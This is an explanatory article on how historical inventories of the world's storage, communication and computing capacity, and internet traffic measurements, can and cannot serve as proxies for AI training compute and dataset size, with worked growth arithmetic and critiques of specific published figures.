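# How well historical data-volume, storage and computing series track AI compute and training data

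## What the series measure and what AI forecasters need from them

Since at least the early 1980s, researchers and companies have tried to estimate how much information the world's machines store, send and process. Some count devices and multiply by what each device can do; others work from network traffic or sales. AI forecasters have used these series because training an AI model takes a great deal of computing power and data, and developers disclose only part of what they use. The forecasters treat counts of the world's computers or stored bytes as proxies for the computing power and data used in AI training, which are harder to measure.

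The long-run series measure storage, communication and computation. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, define storage as keeping information over a considerable time for later retrieval, communication as sending or receiving it over a considerable distance, and computation as transforming it according to a set of instructions. They exclude a computer's working memory from storage because it holds data mainly to help the processor. They divide computers into general-purpose ones, which a user can program for any task (PCs, servers, phones), and application-specific ones, which do one kind of task inside another machine. Graphics processors, the family of chips on which much of AI now runs, count as application-specific.

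AI forecasters care about training compute and dataset size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *Epoch Database Guide*, the manual for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, defines dataset size as the "number of datapoints in the training dataset". For a language model, the datapoints are tokens, the units of text that the model reads, each about four bytes of English. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a common rule that a language model's training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data, where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training on the same text four times instead of once therefore quadruples the training compute without changing the dataset size.

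### Units

Storage and communication are measured in bytes, which can be counted in two ways. Disk makers count the binary digits that the hardware can hold. Hilbert and López instead count optimally compressed bytes, meaning what is left once the best compression methods of 2007 have removed the redundancy, and they explain why in the second part of their article. The choice affects growth rates as well as levels. In their illustration, a megabyte of disk full of uncompressed video in 1986 holds only 0.0167 optimally compressed megabytes, and the same megabyte of disk in 2007 holds a full one, a sixtyfold rise with no change in the hardware. Video is the extreme case. For internet connections, they estimate that better compression had about a threefold effect over the same 21 years.

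Text needs a conversion too. A trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes as plain text, at one byte per character. The best text compression that Hilbert and López cite, 1.21 bits per character, reduces this to about 0.6 terabytes. Hilbert and López also compress each file separately, so they count a film copied onto a million disks a million times, whereas dataset size counts each token once.

The older unit of computing speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Hilbert and López say it has no theoretical advantage, but they chose it because most statistics from the 1980s and 1990s use it. AI researchers count FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure speed in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI doesn't adjust FLOP for numerical precision, so an operation on a short, rough number counts as much as one on a long, exact number. A common unit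 for whole fleets of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion factor, so levels measured in one are hard to compare with levels measured in the other. Growth rates are easier to compare, because the conversion factor cancels out as long as it stays constant over time.

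### Stocks, flows and capacities

The quantities also differ in kind:

| Quantity | Kind of number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| World storage | Stock at one date | Bytes |
| World communication | Flow over a year | Bytes per year |
| World computation | Speed of all machines at one date | MIPS |
| World AI computing capacity | Speed of all AI chips at one date | H100-equivalents |
| Training compute | Total over the training of one model | FLOP |
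| Dataset size | Total for one model | Tokens |

A stock and the flow that feeds it can grow at very different rates. If the world owns 100 disks, buys 10 this year and 20 next year, purchases double but the stock grows only 18%, from 110 to 130. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the flow, measured as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

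Training compute is a total, so calculating it from computing speed requires knowing how long training lasted. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. For example, it estimates that ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, based on about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%. If the developer had run the same chips for twice as long, training compute would have doubled with no change in the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI lists longer training runs among the sources of growth in training compute, along with more and better chips.

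Utilisation is one case of a wider distinction between installed capacity (what all existing devices could do if fully used) and effective capacity (the part that people use). Hilbert and López illustrate it with four households whose internet subscriptions offer 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, for an installed capacity of 10. Weighting each connection by the hours its owner reports spending online gives an average of 0.5, and counting only the moments when data flows gives 0.3. The gap is wider at world scale. If every internet subscription of 2007 had run at full speed all year, together they would have carried 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), whereas the main network carried roughly 0.068 zettabytes.

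López and Hilbert's methods appendix, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate* (2012), reports effective capacity for communication but installed capacity for storage and computation, because of the statistics available. There are no reliable figures on how full the world's disks are, so the storage series tracks the growth of stored data only if disks stay about equally full from year to year.

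### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows at a steady annual rate g multiplies by (1 + g)ⁿ over n years, and

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

World storage capacity grew about 25% a year from 1986 to 2007, according to Hilbert and López's inventory. At that rate, capacity doubles every 3.1 years (ln 2 / ln 1.25) and grows about ninefold in a decade. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is an annual increase of 400%, not 500%. At that rate, compute doubles every 0.43 years (ln 2 / ln 5), or 5.2 months, and grows by a factor of nearly ten million in a decade. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), storage grew about 0.1 a year and compute about 0.7.

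The ten-year figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast. Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth is fourfold to sixfold, and that range alone compounds to anywhere from a one-million-fold to a sixty-million-fold increase over ten years. The arithmetic is more useful for showing how quickly a slow-growing proxy falls behind. A series growing 25% a year falls behind one growing fivefold by a factor of 4 each year, so even if the two matched in the starting year, they would differ by a factor of 16 two years later.

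### Four uses of a proxy

A forecaster may want to know the level of an AI quantity, such as how many H100-equivalents exist today, but often the growth rate is enough. Some want warning that growth is about to speed up or slow down, and some want an upper limit that AI cannot exceed whatever developers decide. A series can be good for one of these purposes and bad for another. The 13.6 zettabytes above were a sound ceiling on internet traffic in 2007, but about 200 times too high as an estimate of its level.

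Economic statisticians have long worked with this problem. The OECD publishes leading indicators that combine several series to flag turning points in national output six to nine months ahead (OECD, 2020). An index reading of 110 is a stronger signal than 101 that output will be above its long-run trend, but it doesn't measure how far above, and the OECD warns users not to infer growth rates from it. The indicators can also give no advance warning in a sudden shock, as in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they fell at the same time as output.

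*Benchmarking and Reconciliation*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's 2017 manual on quarterly national accounts, describes the opposite division of labour. Statisticians use a quick quarterly series, such as an index of industrial production, only for short-term movements, and take the level from a fuller annual count. To judge the quick series, they divide the annual figure by it. The ratio stays constant if the two grow at the same rate and drifts if they diverge. In the manual's worked example, the ratio goes from 2.500 to 2.533 in a year, a drift of 1.3%, and the chapter is largely about correcting for drifts of that size.

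### The AI share

The same ratio governs how far a general series can stand in for AI. Call the fraction of a general total that goes to AI the AI share. Then, by definition,

AI quantity = general total × AI share,

and therefore

AI growth factor = growth factor of the total × growth factor of the share.

If AI's share of the total is steady, AI grows as fast as the total, and a forecaster who wants only the growth rate does not need to know how large the share is. If the share is rising, the general series understates AI's growth by the factor by which the share grows.

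*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses the identity explicitly. It projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold a year, so that the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the rising share accounts for a third of that growth. Epoch AI later estimated that in 2025 the world total tripled and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled, which means OpenAI's share rose by about a third. By these estimates, capacity grew faster than projected and the share somewhat more slowly.

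As an invented example of a faster rise, suppose a general total doubles every year, and the AI share starts at 1% and triples every year until it can rise no further.

| Year | General total | AI share | AI quantity | AI growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | – |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 | 6× |
| 2 | 4,000 | 9% | 360 | 6× |
| 3 | 8,000 | 27% | 2,160 | 6× |
| 4 | 16,000 | 81% | 12,960 | 6× |
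| 5 | 32,000 | 100% | 32,000 | 2.5× |
| 6 | 64,000 | 100% | 64,000 | 2× |

A forecaster in year 0 who assumes that AI will grow as fast as the total expects 160 units in year 4. The true figure is 12,960, which is 81 times as much, because AI's share of the total has risen by that factor. A forecaster who ignores the total and extends AI's own sixfold annual growth goes wrong in year 5, when this method gives 77,760 units, more than twice the total. The total is therefore a poor guide to AI's growth while AI's share is small, but it limits that growth as the share approaches 100%.

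The total also gives little early warning of AI growth. In year 1, AI grows sixfold but accounts for only 50 of the 1,000 units added to the total. If AI had not grown at all, the total would have reached 1,950 instead of 2,000, a difference that a rough world count could easily miss.

How long a share can keep rising depends on where it starts. A share s that grows by a factor r each year reaches 100% after ln(1/s) / ln r years, which is 4.2 years in the table. In a more realistic case from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 33% faster than the world total, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute cannot grow much faster than the total. The share would probably level off sooner, because other users also need chips. Google and Meta, for example, run large recommendation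 systems on theirs.

The total in that case is the world's AI chips, whereas the older inventories count computers of every kind, so an AI share means little unless the total is stated. The choice of total matters most for upper limits. AI compute cannot exceed a total that includes the machines AI uses, so that total is a ceiling even if AI's share of it is unknown. A count of general-purpose computers leaves out graphics processors, so it does not set a ceiling on AI compute.

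Levels are harder to infer because they require the share itself, which is an estimate with its own error. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is this wide even though OpenAI is one of the best-documented companies and had disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Including or excluding the chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers can change the figure by a further 10 to 25%.

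The training compute of a single model depends on the world's total computing capacity, the fraction of that capacity in AI chips, the fraction of those chips that one company uses, the fraction of its chips that it commits to one training run, and the length of the run. The fractions and the run length can all rise for a while, and their growth factors multiply, but no fraction can exceed 100%. Dataset size is the data stock (all the text that exists and could in principle be used for training) multiplied by the fraction that a developer trains on. That fraction cannot exceed 100% either, although the developer can keep increasing training compute by training on the same text again.

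## Device-by-device inventories of the world's information capacity

The broadest count of the world's storage, communication and computing capacity is Hilbert and López's inventory for 1986 to 2007. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) presented the first results in *Science*, and their two-part article of 2012 revised some of them. Earlier researchers had followed two or three dozen technologies for at most three consecutive years. Hilbert and López followed 60 over two decades, 21 analog and 39 digital, including vinyl records, postal letters, hard disks and graphics chips.

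### Counting the devices

The calculation multiplies the number of devices of each type by the performance of one device, and adds up the results:

capacity = sum over all device types of (number of devices × performance per device).

Performance is measured in bytes for a hard disk, bits per second for a phone line and millions of instructions per second (MIPS) for a computer. People keep their devices for years, so the machines in use at any time include older, slower ones. Hilbert and López therefore assign a separate performance figure to each year's models. For example, suppose people own 100 million PCs, and 40 million are new and run at 2,000 MIPS while the rest run at 1,000. The total is 140 billion MIPS. Multiplying all 100 million by the newest model's speed would overstate the total as 200 billion.

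The data came from more than 1,100 sources, including the International Telecommunication Union's subscription statistics, hard-disk industry reports, lists of the fastest supercomputers and manufacturers' specifications. According to the 2011 article, the two researchers filled gaps by interpolation and sought a reasonable middle ground where sources disagreed. Where they had no figures for individual countries, they used at least two profiles, one for the rich countries of the OECD and one for the rest of the world.

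Using one country's figures for others can cause large errors. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) describes an earlier inventory that applied French calling habits (about 9.5 minutes per phone line per day) to the whole world. Better data later put the world average at about 18 minutes, with 21 in the OECD countries and 7 elsewhere.

### Adjusting for compression

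For storage and communication, Hilbert and López convert hardware bytes into optimally compressed bytes. For digital devices the conversion amounts to

optimally compressed bytes = hardware bytes × (compression in use that year ÷ best compression of 2007).

A common video format of 1993 shrank files twentyfold, while the best format of 2007 shrank them sixtyfold. A megabyte of 1993 video on disk therefore counts as 20/60, or 0.33, optimally compressed megabytes, and a megabyte of video from 2000 counts as 0.45. Video compression improved by a factor of 20 from 1986 to 1993, but only by a factor of 3 from 1993 to 2007. For analog media such as videotape, the researchers first calculate how many bits a digital copy would need, then apply the best compression of 2007 to those bits.

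Better compression multiplies the growth in capacity that comes from more devices and better hardware. In Hilbert and López's worked example, the number of devices doubles, the hardware capacity of each device triples, and better compression lets each unit of hardware hold six times as much content. Total information capacity grows 36-fold, while hardware capacity alone grows sixfold.

The adjustment requires knowing what kind of content people kept on each device and in which format. Reliable figures on both are scarce, so Hilbert and López estimated storage and communication only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. They could estimate general-purpose computing year by year because it needs no such adjustment.

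Dienes (2012), in *A Meta Study of 26 “How Much Information” Studies*, reports an argument for counting bytes as they are, without adjusting for compression, because statistics should reflect the facts as far as possible. Hilbert and López accept that their unit is hypothetical, since it describes what the hardware would hold if all content were optimally compressed, but they use it to make different years and media comparable. The choice makes only a modest difference to the level in 2007. By their count, the 276 optimally compressed exabytes on digital devices (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes) occupied 363 exabytes of hardware. An AI forecaster who wants to know whether a dataset would fit on the world's disks needs the hardware figure.

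### Capacity and use

The definition of capacity can change the estimate much more than compression does. The connections of the four households above count as 10, 0.5 or 0.3 megabits per second, depending on the definition. The owner of the slowest line reports being online three hours a day, but data flows through the line for only 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes.

Hilbert and López repeat the exercise for the world's internet connections in 2007. People reported using the internet for an average of 1.6 hours a day, and counting only those hours reduces the installed capacity from 13.6 zettabytes to 0.907 zettabytes. The survey data therefore remove most of the gap between installed and effective capacity, but the result is still 13 times the traffic on the main network.

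Television and radio sets could have received 15.9 zettabytes in 2007 if they had run all day (installed capacity), but they actually received 1.9 (effective capacity). The ratio of installed to effective broadcasting capacity changed little, from 9 in 1986 to 8.4 in 2007, so both measures give nearly the same growth rate. A forecaster who needs only the growth rate could use whichever measure is easier to obtain.

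Hilbert and López also estimated, from the hours people spend at their machines, that people used between 6% and 9% of the world's installed general-purpose computing capacity throughout the period. This is an upper estimate, because a processor is mostly idle while its owner reads or types. Supercomputers, the machines in the inventory most like an AI data centre, made up 0.3% of installed general-purpose capacity in 2007 but 4% of the capacity in use, because they run for more hours a day.

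### What the inventory found

The table gives the levels at both ends of the period and the growth between the four benchmark years. The growth rates for the shorter periods are calculated from the published totals. The levels for communication and general-purpose computing come from the 2011 article and the rest from 2012. The figures for application-specific computers are the total for all computers minus the general-purpose part.

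| Series | 1986 | 2007 | Yearly growth 1986–93 | 1993–2000 | 2000–07 | 1986–2007, as published in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (exabytes) | 2.6 | 309 | 29% | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Broadcasting (exabytes a year) | 432 | 1,900 | 7% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Telecommunication (exabytes a year) | 0.28 | 65 | 8% | 25% | 62% | 28% |
| General-purpose computing (MIPS) | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10¹² | 47% | 82% | 56% | 61% |
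| Application-specific computing (MIPS) | 4.3 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 71% | 88% | 99% | 86% |

Computing grew much faster than storage or communication, but all three grew much more slowly than the compute used to train frontier language models, which has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Annual growth varied widely around most of the long-run averages. Telecommunication grew 8% a year while it consisted mainly of phone calls, 25% a year over the next seven years, and 62% a year once broadband had arrived, for an overall average of 28%. Growth in general-purpose computing peaked at 88% in 1998 and then slowed. In a 2011 interview for Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps*, Hilbert called the growth rates "pretty stable" and said that one could extrapolate them for a couple of years. The totals support that for broadcasting, but much less for computing and not at all for telecommunication.

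The commonly quoted 25% annual growth rate for storage is also misleading because it includes analog media. In 1986, the world stored most of its information on analog videotape, and less than 1% was digital. The digital share rose to 25%, or about 14 exabytes, by 2000 and to 94% by 2007. Digital storage therefore grew about 54% a year between 2000 and 2007, twice as fast as the total. Analog media such as tapes and records slowed the total's growth until they became a small share of it. AI developers train on digital files, so the digital rate is the better comparison for AI.

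The composition of the total also limits its use for AI. Hard disks accounted for 52% of storage in 2007, optical discs such as CDs and DVDs for 28% and paper for 0.007%. The information on paper had more than doubled, from 8.7 to 19.4 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), but everything else grew much faster. A series made up mostly of disks full of video and music is a poor measure of how much text people have written.

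### Why the 2011 and 2012 figures differ

The abstract of the *Science* article gives yearly growth of 23% for storage, 28% for telecommunication, 6% for broadcasting and 58% for general-purpose computing. The 2012 article gives 25%, 28%, 7% and 61%. Hilbert and López say an updated appendix slightly changed some of the 2007 figures, but those changes are too small to explain the difference. For example, the 2007 storage estimate was revised from 295 to 309 exabytes, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth over 21 years.

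Population growth explains most of the difference between the growth rates in the 2011 abstract and those implied by the article's totals. The abstract's rates match growth per head, although the abstract doesn't label them that way. Elsewhere in the article, Hilbert and López write that general-purpose computing capacity per head doubled every 18 months and telecommunication capacity per head every 34 months, or about 59% and 28% a year. Storage per head grew from 539 megabytes to about 44,500, or 23% a year, while the article's totals imply 25%.

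Telecommunication is the exception. The totals in the 2011 article imply growth of 30% a year, but the 2012 article still gives 28%. Hilbert and López probably lowered the 2007 total, because telecommunication's share of all communication in that year is 3.3% in the 2011 article but less than 3% in the 2012 article.

The 2012 rates are the right ones for comparisons with AI because they describe totals, as figures for AI compute do. The 3-percentage-point difference in the annual growth of general-purpose computing compounds to a factor of about 1.5 over 21 years.

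The communication totals contain a different kind of discrepancy. The 2012 article's summary of results says the world communicated 1.15 zettabytes in 2007, but the 2011 article gives 1.9 zettabytes for broadcasting alone in that year and 1.2 for 2000. Later in the 2012 article, Hilbert and López give 1,150 exabytes (1.15 zettabytes) for 2000 and 1.9 zettabytes of broadcasting for 2007. The 1.15 zettabytes in the summary is almost certainly the 2000 figure under the wrong date, since growth from 432 exabytes in 1986 to 1.15 zettabytes in 2007 would be under 5% a year instead of the published 7%.

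Hilbert repeated the slip in his 2015 review, where he compared the 1.15 zettabytes with another team's finding that Americans alone consumed 3.6 zettabytes in 2008. He described the American figure as more than three times the world's, but it is less than twice the correct world total.

### The shift to graphics chips

For AI, the most important result is the shift in which machines do the world's computing. General-purpose computers' share of total capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007. Among the rest, microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and household appliances, led until the mid-1990s, when graphics processors overtook them. Hilbert and López note that the highly parallel structure of graphics processors makes them more effective than ordinary processors for a range of complex algorithms. That structure later made them useful for training neural networks.

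The often-quoted 58% growth rate, and the 61% that replaced it, therefore cover only general-purpose computing, which excludes the hardware AI came to use. All other computing capacity grew 86% a year. A forecaster in 1986 who used general-purpose computing as a proxy for all computing would have underestimated the world's capacity in 2007 by a factor of about 13, because the general-purpose share of the total fell by that factor.

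The general-purpose series would also have misled anyone watching PCs and servers for early signs of a change in the growth of the world's computing power. Its growth slowed from 82% a year in the late 1990s to 56% after 2000, while growth in the capacity of all computers combined rose from 87% to 95%.

Hilbert and López warn that their count of application-specific computers is the least complete part of their work. It covers only microcontrollers, graphics processors and digital signal processors, which convert between analog and digital signals in devices such as modems and CD players. They wanted to show that application-specific computers had more capacity than general-purpose ones, and a sample was enough for that. Counting the missing chips would strengthen this result by pushing the general-purpose share below 3%. The 86% growth rate is less certain, because it is based on three product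 groups and the rate for the whole category could be higher or lower.

The inventory does not measure AI compute, even though it includes graphics chips. In 2007 almost all of these chips drew images on screens, so their total capacity was an upper limit on what AI could have used and far more than it did use. The categories are also out of date, because people now program graphics chips for many other tasks. Anyone who extended the series would have to decide again how to classify these chips, and that decision could move most of the world's capacity from one category to the other.

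### Why MIPS converts poorly to FLOP/s

An instruction is a single step in a program, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, fetching data from memory or jumping to another part of the program. Hilbert and López rate computers in MIPS on Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program that contains none of the arithmetic on decimal numbers that FLOP/s measures. Some processors can also apply one instruction to many numbers at once. A chip that executes a billion instructions per second may therefore perform several billion FLOP per second on one program and none on another.

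Hilbert and López acknowledge that a MIPS rating depends on a computer's design and on how fast data can enter and leave it, so the measure favours some machines over others. One alternative, the SPEC tests, changed too often to give a consistent series. FLOP/s was standard only for supercomputers and graphics processors. Hilbert and López converted FLOP/s into MIPS for these machines, so most of their 2007 computing total comes from converted figures.

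A forecaster who turns the total back into FLOP/s has to make a second conversion. Katja Grace of AI Impacts (Grace 2016) treats the two units as roughly equal. That may be good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it would be unwise to rely on it for anything finer. Growth rates may be distorted too, because the ratio between the units is unlikely to have stayed constant as the world's capacity moved from ordinary processors to highly parallel ones.

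Hilbert and López say the basis for their computing estimates is "less solid" than the basis for their storage and communication estimates. Shannon's information theory provides a principled unit for information, but no accepted theory provides one for computation. They also adjust the storage figures for better compression but don't adjust the computing figures for better algorithms, because nobody has statistics on which algorithms the world's computers run and how often. The omission could be large, because by their reckoning an algorithm that halves a task's running time is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. The computing series is therefore comparable with training compute, which also ignores better algorithms, but not with what AI systems can do.

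### Other inventories

Peter Lyman, Hal Varian and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried in 2000 and 2003 to count only new and original information. They estimated that the world produced 2 to 3 exabytes of it in 1999 and 5.4 in 2002. Hilbert and López's estimates for 2000 are far higher, at 54 exabytes of storage and 1,150 of communication. Television accounts for much of the gap. The Berkeley team counted the original programmes that stations produced in 2002, about 31 million hours or 69 petabytes. Hilbert and López counted every programme each time a set displayed it, which came to 1.1 million petabytes in 2000.

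The Berkeley approach is closer to dataset size, which also counts each item once. But it requires a definition of "new", and Hilbert and López doubt that a workable one exists, since every text recombines words that others have used. They imagine putting all the world's files on one disk and compressing them together. Whatever remained would be the world's unique information. Nobody can do this for the whole world, but AI developers do something similar on a smaller scale when they remove duplicate pages from training text.

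Roger Bohn and James Short (2009) measured the information Americans consume outside work. The 2008 total was 3.6 zettabytes, 1.3 trillion hours or about 1,080 trillion words, depending on the unit. Video, including computer games, accounts for nearly all the bytes, but radio and web browsing have substantial shares of the hours and words. Consumption grew slowly from 1980 to 2008, by 5.4% a year in bytes and 2.6% in hours. People have only so many hours in a day, so consumption grows slowly even when the capacity to store and send data grows fast. A consumption series would therefore be a poor guide to AI training, which doesn't require people to take in the data.

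Short, Bohn and Chaitanya Baru (2011) took another approach in a study of company servers. They multiplied the dollars that companies spent on servers by the performance that a dollar buys:

capacity = sum over spending categories of (dollars spent × performance per dollar).

The method works where sales figures are better than counts of machines, but it assumes that companies buy the most efficient servers for their needs. If they overpay or buy the wrong machines, the estimate is too high. Short, Bohn and Baru also measured the servers' work in bytes processed, which, unlike MIPS, can be compared with storage and communication. They estimated that servers are in use about a third of the time, which agrees with Hilbert and López's estimate.

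These differences led Dienes, a former statistician at Hungary's central statistical office, to propose a standard system of information accounts, modelled on the national accounts that economists use. He compared 26 studies and found that most do not define exactly which people, organisations or devices they cover. Flows are the hardest to compare because, unlike stocks, they usually cannot be summed. If a country is treated as a single unit, for example, only its international traffic is counted. *International Production and Dissemination of Information* (Bounie and Gille, 2012) describes similar problems with originals, copies and the value of information. Without common standards, a growth rate is reliable only within a single study that uses the same definitions throughout, and joining one team's 2000 figure to another's 2007 figure can give a very misleading rate.

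### How large the errors are

Hilbert and López call their figures approximations and give no error ranges, so the errors have to be estimated by comparison with other sources. For storage, the market-research firm IDC estimated that the world's digital devices had a hardware capacity of 264 exabytes in 2007. Hilbert and López's estimate of 363 exabytes is more than a third higher, even though IDC also counted working memory, which should have made its total larger. Hilbert and López could not trace the reasons for the difference because IDC's data are proprietary.

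For computing, Grace offers a rough check based on prices. At about half a cent per MIPS, the world's computers in 2007 would have been worth around $1 trillion, a plausible 1.5% of that year's world output. This check would reveal a 100-fold error but probably not a threefold one, because the price per MIPS differs greatly between servers and graphics cards.

Errors of this size affect long-run growth rates much less than levels. If the 2007 storage total were too high or too low by a factor of two and the 1986 total were correct, true yearly growth over the 21 years would be about 21% or 30% instead of 25%. The same error would change yearly growth in general-purpose computing from 61% to roughly 56% or 66%. Over a seven-year period the effect is three times as large, because a factor of two spread over seven years is about 10% a year. The long-run rates are therefore the most dependable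 numbers in the inventory, and the changes in growth between periods are less certain.

The benchmarks in the storage and communication series are seven years apart, too infrequent to date a turning point, so these series are of little use as an early warning. None of the series can show what share of the capacity goes to AI, so a forecaster has to find that figure elsewhere.

### Updates since 2007

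*Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) extends the storage series to 2014, when it puts the world's storage capacity at 4.6 zettabytes. Capacity had grown by an average of about 30% a year since 1986. The totals imply growth of 47% a year between 2007 and 2014, up from 28% earlier. The rate rose because by 2007 there was little analog storage left to slow the total, and digital storage had already been growing at about 54% a year.

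The new benchmark is weaker than the earlier ones. For 2007 to 2014, Hilbert drew on a mix of estimates, including IDC's, so the update is not independent of the market figures. He also says the series uses the best compression of 2014, but its earlier totals match those that used the best compression of 2007. Either compression hardly improved in those seven years, or the two parts of the series are in slightly different units.

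The telecommunication series has been updated twice. The first update, for 2014, covers 172 countries with 96% of the world's population. According to *Methodological Updates 2014* (2015), it keeps the earlier assumptions for fixed-line phones and older mobile networks. The second extends the series to 2017 for 168 countries.

Hilbert and López's web page for the project lists no update for computing. Their count of the world's graphics chips still ends in 2007, and AI forecasters have extrapolated later figures from it.

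## Internet traffic measurements and forecasts

Hilbert and López's telecommunication series, which grew 28% a year from 1986 to 2007, has gaps of several years between its benchmarks. Estimates of internet traffic are published more often and continue to the present. Companies have spent large sums based on traffic forecasts, and the accuracy of those forecasts can be checked against later measurements.

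### How researchers measure traffic

The best early record of internet traffic comes from NSFNET, the long-distance backbone of the American internet. The US National Science Foundation funded it until the end of 1994 and measured nearly all the traffic that crossed it. Commercial operators then took over, and most did not publish their figures. CAIDA, an internet measurement centre, described the result in its slides as "no real data since 1995".

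Since then, researchers have had to work from partial sources, each with its own bias. *Growth of the Internet*, by the AT&T researchers Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), reviews the main ones. Exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, often publish their totals. Traffic at the London exchange grew about 300% a year between early 1999 and early 2001, but the number of member networks rose by two-thirds in the first of those years, so traffic per member probably grew only about 120%. In the United States, most backbone traffic had already moved from the public exchanges to private links between operators.

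Operators' own reports have different problems. AboveNet was the only large American operator that still published detailed figures, and the total traffic across its links grew about 200% a year. That total counts each packet of data once for every link it crosses, perhaps three times on average. AboveNet was also expanding to Japan and Europe, so its packets were probably crossing more links than before, which would inflate the growth rate. An operator's traffic can also grow because it takes customers from its rivals, which does not increase worldwide traffic.

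Coffman and Odlyzko put most weight on institutions whose users were already well connected, such as universities and research networks. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic from the US to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001. Traffic on many similar networks also nearly doubled each year.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, collects traffic figures from governments, but most don't supply them. In the 2026 survey, 29% of countries reported fixed-broadband traffic and 37% reported mobile traffic (ITU, 2026). ITU also revises earlier estimates with each annual edition, so comparing editions is risky. It estimated monthly mobile traffic in low-income countries at 2.2 gigabytes per subscription in the 2025 edition and 3.4 in the November 2026 edition, but some of that 55% increase may be due to revision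 rather than growth.

### Growth in the 1990s

NSFNET traffic grew from 1 terabyte in December 1990 to 16.3 terabytes in December 1994, almost exactly doubling every year. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that US backbones were carrying about 1,500 terabytes a month by the end of 1996, roughly 90 times as much as two years earlier. They attribute the jump mainly to web browsers, which made the internet usable for the general public, and to subscribers of online services such as AOL, who began using the internet at about the same time. Traffic then went back to roughly doubling each year and reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. "Doubling" here means growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, because the data are poor.

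Growth averaged 170% to 185% a year over the whole decade. That average matches neither the ordinary years nor the two exceptional ones, so it would have been a bad basis for a forecast.

Before the public internet took over, companies sent most of their data over private lines, and this traffic grew about 30% a year from the 1970s through most of the 1990s. Coffman and Odlyzko note that the world's installed computing power nearly doubled each year for much of that period. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies traffic by 14, while annual doubling multiplies computing power by 1,024. Using data traffic as a proxy for computing power would therefore have underestimated its growth over a decade by a factor of up to about 70.

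### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s many people believed that internet traffic was growing far faster than it was. In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce white paper reported that traffic doubled every 100 days, which is a 12.5-fold increase each year. According to a message Odlyzko (2010) sent to a mailing list for network engineers, the department had cited a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest backbone operators.

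Odlyzko found that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore were describing growth in the capacity of UUNET's network alone, not in the traffic on it. In 1998 Sidgmore said fairly explicitly that UUNET was growing faster than the rest of the industry and gaining market share. At the same event, the engineer Bob Lucky asked him about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. O'Dell wrote at the end of 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. However, Jessica Yu, who worked at UUNET in those years, remembered hearing O'Dell present network traffic as doubling every 100 days.

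Capacity is a poor stand-in for traffic because operators add it in large steps and leave much of it idle. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States. JANET's daily statistics show that traffic rose by less than a third over the following days, and utilisation on working days fell from nearly 60% to about 35%, although its press release described use of the new capacity as "brisk". On the SWITCH link, capacity grew 165% a year and traffic grew 88%.

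Within months of the Commerce Department's paper, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) published a better estimate in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, putting growth at about 100% a year. Their later work includes a simple check of the fastest version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. If the 15 terabytes a month on NSFNET at the end of 1994 had grown at that rate, US backbones would have carried about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, or a continuous 5 megabits per second for each of 150 million American users. Most users at the time had modems with a maximum speed of 28 kilobits per second and used them for less than an hour a day. The implied total was about 10,000 times the real one and a third of what the world's broadband networks carry today.

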